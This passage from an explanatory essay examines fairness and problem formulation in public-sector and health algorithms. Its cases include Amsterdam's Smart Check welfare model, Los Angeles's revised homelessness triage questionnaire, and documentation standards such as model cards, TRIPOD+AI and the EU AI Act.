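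Giovanola and Tiribelli object more broadly that most work on health algorithms treats fairness as the absence of bias, and bias as a matter of who gets what. They argue that fairness also requires respect for people, both as equals and as individuals with their own lives and plans. They take two requirements of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls: people should have fair opportunities, and the inequalities that remain should not be at the expense of the worst off. They also adopt Rainer Forst's "right to justification", which is people's right to demand reasons for the arrangements that affect them.

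They give the example of an insurer whose model ignores race and sex but charges smokers more. In the United States, smoking is especially common among people in harsh conditions who already struggle to get health care, so the model could worsen an existing disadvantage even though smoking looks like a neutral fact about a person's choices.

Teams can't use their account to decide when a reason is good enough or how to weigh one person's respect against another's care. Teams also still need numbers to find out, for example, that a model misses more cases among women. But the objection is right that the formulas leave out whether the people affected would accept the decision to use the model at all, which became a central question in Amsterdam.

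### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The same year, the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. The government had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city immediately disclosed all the code and documents that reporters requested.

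The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but find problems in a larger share of those cases. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The model used 15 features, including a person's assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

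#### The label and the choice of fairness measure

The target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that the city admitted this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The label also didn't necessarily mean fraud, since an investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a request to correct the paperwork. Because staff had chosen whom to investigate, more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people.

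Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

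The model was unfair to Dutch applicants when judged by how often a flag was wrong, but unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the other three measures.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong, arguing that this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people. The reasoning is sensible, but the chosen measure doesn't protect honest people in each group equally. Judging by the figures, about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were not worth investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 35% of the non-Dutch ones.

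All of these measures except the share flagged also depend on past investigators having been right. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with migrants, some of the flags counted as correct would have been mistakes, and the measures would not have revealed the errors.

#### Reweighting the data

The city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts reviewed the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

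To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. This can work as in the following invented example. Suppose the labels mark 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 60 marked non-Western applicants counts as about 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25, the marked and unmarked applicants each count as 50 cases in total. Counting each of the 40 marked Western applicants as 1.25 and each of the other 60 as about 0.83 gives the same totals, so the model trains on data in which both groups are equally likely to be marked as worth investigating.

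In effect, this applies the assumption that "we're all equal" to the training data. But the city tested the model by counting wrong flags, so it trusted investigators' decisions about who had been wrongly flagged. A team can reweight data just to move errors from one group to another, without believing that the groups are equal. Still, it should know whether it is assuming equality or only moving errors, because the two call for different tests.

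After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked, also grew. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure when base rates differ, but a poor model can sometimes be improved on several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes slightly too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

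#### The clients' objections

The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved the plan. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021 and did not approve it. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but the council stopped cooperating after six months. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

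Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may have been right about their distrust, but that doesn't answer their argument about proportion. The city had asked how to divide wrongful investigations fairly between groups, while the council asked why applicants should accept the system at all. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on the city's research platform, credits the council with "valuable input" and doesn't mention that it opposed the project.

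Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting the model for nationality could still leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. His objection is hard to address because the number of groups grows quickly as more characteristics are combined, and each group contains fewer people to test.

#### The pilot and its end

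Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the city's register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Staff checked flagged applications before deciding whether to reject them, but a flag now had real consequences for applicants.

The model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

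The training data easily explains the excess of flags. More than half of the cases in it needed investigation, so a model trained on it will tend to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. A higher cutoff might have fixed this. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since there were fewer than 1,600 applications, and the applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test. Whatever the cause, equal figures on one set of applications did not guarantee equal figures on the next.

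De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later explained that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city last changed the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry in September 2025. The entry lists the model as out of use, but still describes it as more even-handed than the existing process and better than staff at spotting applications to investigate. It leaves out the pilot's results.

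Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that going back was also a decision, and that the old process has its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, largely agrees and asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old system discriminates, but says the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and the burden of paperwork. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts similarly suggests that preventing fraud in the first place may be better.

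De Zwart instead proposed a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Such a model would still make mistakes, and the city would still have to check whether it overlooked some groups more than others. But a person it wrongly flagged might get an unnecessary offer of help instead of a visit from an investigator.

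## Writing the concepts down and opening them to challenge

Amsterdam's benefit recipients could argue with Smart Check because the city had shown them its plans. Most people whom a model scores never see such plans, and the plans often don't record what the team meant by its key word. Casacuberta and colleagues therefore want teams to write a short statement, which they call a justificatory explanation. It has three parts:

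1. how the team understands its key concepts, such as health
2. how that understanding led to its decisions about the target, the data and the model
3. the reasons that, in the team's view, justify those decisions.

An explanation can describe what happened, justify it, or do both. If someone shoves a stranger and says "I had to", they have given no reason others can assess. If they add that a car was about to hit the stranger, others can judge whether the shove was right.

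The statement is good enough if outsiders can follow how the team understood the concept and why its decisions followed, even if they disagree. For example, a reader who thinks health means more than working organs could see why a team counted pauses in breathing and still think it should have measured something else. The low threshold makes sense because philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of health and a team can't wait until they do, but it also means that even a perfectly clear statement doesn't guarantee a good project.

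Developers already write two kinds of document that could include the statement. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describes a trained model's intended uses, training data and test results. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, describes a dataset's purpose, collection method and suitable uses. The suggested questions for a model card include whether the model will inform decisions about matters central to human life, such as health or safety. The snoring app's team could answer "yes, health" without saying what it means by health, and the justificatory explanation would add that definition.

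The gap matters more when teams build on each other's work. If the snoring team buys a ready-made model that detects "abnormal" breathing, it also gets the seller's idea of normal breathing.

### A statement for the snoring app

Suppose the app's team defines health as normal function. Its statement might read as follows (all the details are invented):

> In this project, a healthy sleeper is someone whose airway stays open at night about as well as is typical for their age and sex. The app predicts whether a sleep clinic would count at least 5 breathing disturbances an hour, because many doctors treat 5 as the start of mild sleep apnea. The training data come from 600 adults who spent a night in a sleep clinic with a phone beside the bed. The team considered predicting daytime tiredness instead, but only 80 of the 600 had answered questions about it. The app tells users to see a doctor if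 their chance of apnea is above 10%, which treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The team considers this reasonable because apnea can lead to heart disease and stroke, while a false alarm leads only to an unneeded doctor's visit.

A critical reader could follow all of this and still have questions.

| What the team wrote | What a reader could ask |
|---|---|
| Health is what is typical for a person's age and sex. | Why is the cutoff 5 for both a woman of 30 and a man of 80? |
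| The data come from people at a sleep clinic. | Did doctors already suspect apnea in them? If so, will the app work for people whom no doctor has referred? |
| Too few people had answered questions about tiredness. | Could the team ask the other 520? Whom will the app miss if it doesn't? |
| One missed case is as bad as nine false alarms. | Who chose nine, and do users and sleep doctors agree? |
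| A false alarm costs only a visit to the doctor. | Is that true for a lorry driver, or for someone who has to pay for the visit? |

Asking about the cutoff reveals a contradiction. The team says that health depends on what is typical for a person's age and sex, but its target uses the same cutoff for everyone. The team could set separate cutoffs by age and sex, or it could admit that it is following a clinical convention and not its own definition. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed this, because the model could perfectly predict which side of the single cutoff each person falls on.

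Sometimes a statement could give readers a reason to reject a whole project. Casacuberta and colleagues imagine a video surveillance system meant to prevent crime by predicting people's intentions from cues such as their faces and the way they walk. The team would have to write down how walking is connected to criminal intentions, and a reviewer could then ask whether any sound theory supports that connection.

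### Three objections

One objection is that a team's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Others can still judge those reasons, but a statement written late may leave out the options the team rejected. A team should therefore write the first version early, date it, and keep it when the project changes. If the researcher who studied complications of diabetes had done this, any reader could have asked about the switch from heart disease to kidney function.

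Another objection is that developers have no training in philosophy. Casacuberta and colleagues reply that they are only asking developers to write down ideas they already use. They add that teams may need help from philosophers or social scientists, and should be more thorough the more a system could affect people's lives. Their reply is a little optimistic, because the members of a team may not share the same idea. The staff at CarCorp, for example, disagreed about what made a good lead. But the exercise would still have been useful there, because trying to write down a definition would have revealed the disagreement.

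Guerdan and colleagues make the most practical objection to fixing a target before training. They compare doing so to blindfolding people who have to make do with existing data. They point to similar failures of advance planning in other fields. City planners who imposed grand designs often destroyed neighbourhoods that worked, and many software developers have replaced rigid plans with short cycles of work and regular reviews.

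This is a good argument against freezing a definition, but a team can write one down and still revise it. How much it needs to write depends on how big the change is. One line in a log would have been enough for each small repair in the veterinary project. If a team replaces the outcome altogether, it should rewrite the statement and explain why.

Written statements would also help the next team. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that before reusing a target, a team should compare the old project with its own, including their aims, data and reasons for choosing the target. The new team can only do this if the old team recorded its reasons.

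Early written statements could also bring in outside expertise. The project to detect coeliac disease had strong support and was close to completion when one data scientist, who happened to read biostatistics papers, noticed the flaw in its training data. The data scientist learned of a statistical method that suited the data only after the project had ended. If someone had sent an early statement to a biostatistician, the project might have been saved.

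### Who gets to question the formulation, and when

Problems with a formulation can stay hidden for a long time if nobody outside the team examines it. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. More than 90% of the cases it flagged were wrongly flagged, but the agency discovered this only after more than two years, when the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

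Kawakami and colleagues wanted to help public agencies decide whether to build an AI system at all, whereas most toolkits for responsible AI assume that decision has already been made. Over eight months they worked with 32 people, including managers, developers, frontline workers and advocates, from four American agencies and three community advocacy groups. They wrote 132 questions for a team to discuss, on four topics: the system's goals and intended use, social and legal considerations, the limits of the data and model, and how the organisation will govern the system.

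The participants were especially interested in questions about how different people see the same thing, such as what problem the tool should solve or what makes a decision fair. They said agencies don't deliberately discuss these questions today. The agencies planned to try the guidebook in pilots. The design study shows which questions people think are important, but not whether asking them stops bad projects.

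The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, has a similar guide for public agencies, *To AI or Not to AI* (2025). An agency following it starts with its most important problems and lists possible solutions before asking whether AI could be one of them. The agency then publishes its decision. Starting with problems would have suited members of Amsterdam's Participation Council, who thought the city was working on the wrong one.

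A shorter set of questions may be enough when the participants know the work well. Patel, Lopez-martinez and colleagues (2022), in *User-centred design for machine learning in health care*, held six workshops with care managers at an academic medical centre. They used four questions:

- Which of the care managers' problems can be solved?
- What can machine learning add that other tools can't?
- How would a prediction lead to action?
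- What should the model be rewarded for?

Asking the last question gives care managers a say in the objective, which teams often leave to the software's defaults. A nurse who visits patients at home would probably not suggest training a model to predict next year's bills.

People can also show their disagreements in a diagram. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) proposes that the people involved in a problem diagram its causes together. For example, developers might draw an arrow from "illness" to "health care costs". A patient could add that people without a car miss appointments, which lowers their costs without making them healthier. The paper cites a long record of communities using such diagrams for other purposes. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the diagrams lead to better targets in machine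 learning.

Timing is a problem for all these methods. A formulation is easiest to change before anyone has built anything, but that is also when it is hardest to discuss. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024), organisers of such projects reported that few participants understood the aim until they saw a model do something. Several recommended showing a demonstration model early. The snoring team could do this with just two mock-up screens for an exhausted night-shift worker, one reading "no problem found" and the other "you are not getting enough sleep". Most people would have an opinion about which screen the app should show, even without knowing what a target variable is.

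In practice, teams rarely give outsiders this much influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 projects that involved the public or other stakeholders. Most consulted people only about parts of the user interface, and just three involved community members from beginning to end. In 47, project leaders chose whom to involve based on assumptions about people's backgrounds, and they often recruited whoever was easy to reach or volunteered. Users of a snoring app designed this way might get to change its colours but not how it defines apnea.

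### How Los Angeles redefined "vulnerable"

A project in Los Angeles gave outsiders a say in the target. The city has far more homeless people than homes to offer them, and federal rules require it to put the most vulnerable first. For years, case workers measured vulnerability with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which gives each person a score from 0 to 17. Many other American communities used it too. In December 2020, its developer announced that communities should phase it out.

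CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) describes a three-year project to revise the questionnaire. The researchers set up a community advisory board of 20 people, of whom 73% had been homeless and 59% worked for homelessness services. A second group of about 15 people came from public agencies, funders and other organisations.

#### Choosing the target

To test the old score, the researchers needed an outcome that showed who had really been vulnerable. They presented several options to both groups, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and let the groups guide the choice. The result was a yes-or-no target called "adverse events". A person counts as vulnerable if at least one of these things happens within two years of the assessment:

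- an emergency visit or hospital stay at a county health facility
- a stay in a county mental health crisis unit
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- death, as recorded by the medical examiner.

The researchers linked this target to 71,747 past assessments of 54,543 people. They also adjusted the data to account for the housing some people had received, since a home may have prevented the events that would have marked them as vulnerable.

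For accuracy they used the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. For fairness they used a version of the false negative rate that works with scores:

E[1 − p | Y = 1]

Here p is the predicted probability of an adverse event, and Y = 1 means that it happened. Suppose the tool gave an average probability of 0.56 to White clients who later had an event and 0.50 to Black clients who did. The rates would be 44% and 50%, so the tool would underestimate the risk for Black clients by 6 percentage points more than for White clients.

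| | Old questionnaire | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 19 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Gap between Black and White clients | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap between Latinx and White clients | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |

The old questionnaire predicted vulnerability, as the community groups understood it, barely better than guessing. A model built only for accuracy reached an AUC of 0.64, and the researchers accepted a lower AUC to narrow the gaps. They calculated the final figures on about a third of the assessments, set aside at the start.

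#### What the board changed

The board and the planning group approved the target and also helped shape the questions. When the researchers showed them a draft that an algorithm had shortened, they objected that it was too short and left out important topics, and the researchers restored some questions. Board members then rewrote most of the 19 questions to make them clearer and less distressing, voted on the wording and practised the interviews with each other. In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, people were comfortable with the new version.

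The researchers did not run a parallel project without a board, so nobody knows what target they would have chosen alone. The improvement in accuracy is also modest, and an AUC of 0.60 is a weak basis for deciding who gets a home. But the project shows that people without technical training can help choose a target and overrule an algorithm's choice of questions.

Their target has faults similar to those in earlier cases. All five kinds of event come from public records, so the target misses someone who is assaulted in a tent and never goes to a county hospital. Jail bookings are also a biased record, because they depend partly on whom the police arrest. In a tool like COMPAS, heavier policing of a group makes its members look more dangerous, which can harm them, but here it would help them by moving them up the queue for housing.

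The researchers treat their definition as provisional. CESTTRR advises other communities to repeat the process instead of copying the tool, and warns against assuming that adverse events are the right target for young people or families. It also advises against refusing housing to everyone below some score, because being vulnerable is different from needing a particular kind of housing. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), the Los Angeles housing authority now uses the revised tool but still uses the old score as a factor in deciding eligibility.

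### Does writing things down change decisions?

There is little evidence that documents change what developers do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling some of them to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics made no detectable difference to their decisions. This suggests that a sensible document can have no effect, but a code of ethics is much more general than a statement about one project, so the study doesn't show that justificatory explanations would fail.

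Boyd (2021) found better results for datasheets in an experiment where 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud while working with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. The 11 who had a datasheet mentioned the problems earlier and more often than the others. The sample is small, and noticing a problem is only a first step toward changing a target because of it.

Developers also tend to leave out the most useful parts. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, while the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the most neglected. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found that in 7,433 dataset descriptions on the same site, the section on what to consider before using the data had the least content. Developers could easily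 neglect a new section on the meaning of "health", because it also takes thought and may reveal a weakness.

Outside assessors could press teams to complete their documents. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), an assessor rates how fully a team has documented its problem formulation and whether it has involved everyone with a stake in the project. The best documentation ratings go to teams that have recorded everything in an accessible form, which would discourage empty sections. But a team that carefully documented its choice of health care costs as a measure of need would also do well on those points, so the assessor still has to examine the choice itself.

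### What rules and reporting standards require

Researchers who publish a prediction model in a medical journal may have to follow TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024. They define the outcome their model predicts, explain why they chose it, and report whether they assessed it the same way across social groups. If the outcome depends on judgement, they describe the people who judged it. They also report how they involved patients and the public, or state that they didn't. These items cover much of a justificatory explanation, but researchers usually fill in such a checklist when they write the article, long after choosing the outcome.

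STANDING Together, a set of recommendations published in 2025, asks the makers of health datasets to describe which groups the data include, which are missing, and what biases they know of. It also asks people who use the data to check how their systems perform for groups at risk of harm. Neither document is a law, and a company that sells an app without publishing a study could ignore both.

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. This is close to a legal duty to write down the link between proxy and construct. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

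The Act also requires these developers to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that it doesn't say how. The paper proposes a "data bias profile", a set of measurements that would accompany a dataset and warn users about particular kinds of bias. In its experiments, having too few people from a disadvantaged group in the training data did less damage than expected, while biased labels could do much more, especially when combined with features that reveal a person's group. A developer who only counts the people from each group in the data could therefore miss the more serious problem.

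The profile is easy to produce because it needs no information from outside the dataset. But no one can tell from hospital bills how many sick people stayed at home. A developer could comply with Article 10 by writing that the bills are supposed to measure health need, and an auditor would then know which assumption to check against patients' actual health.
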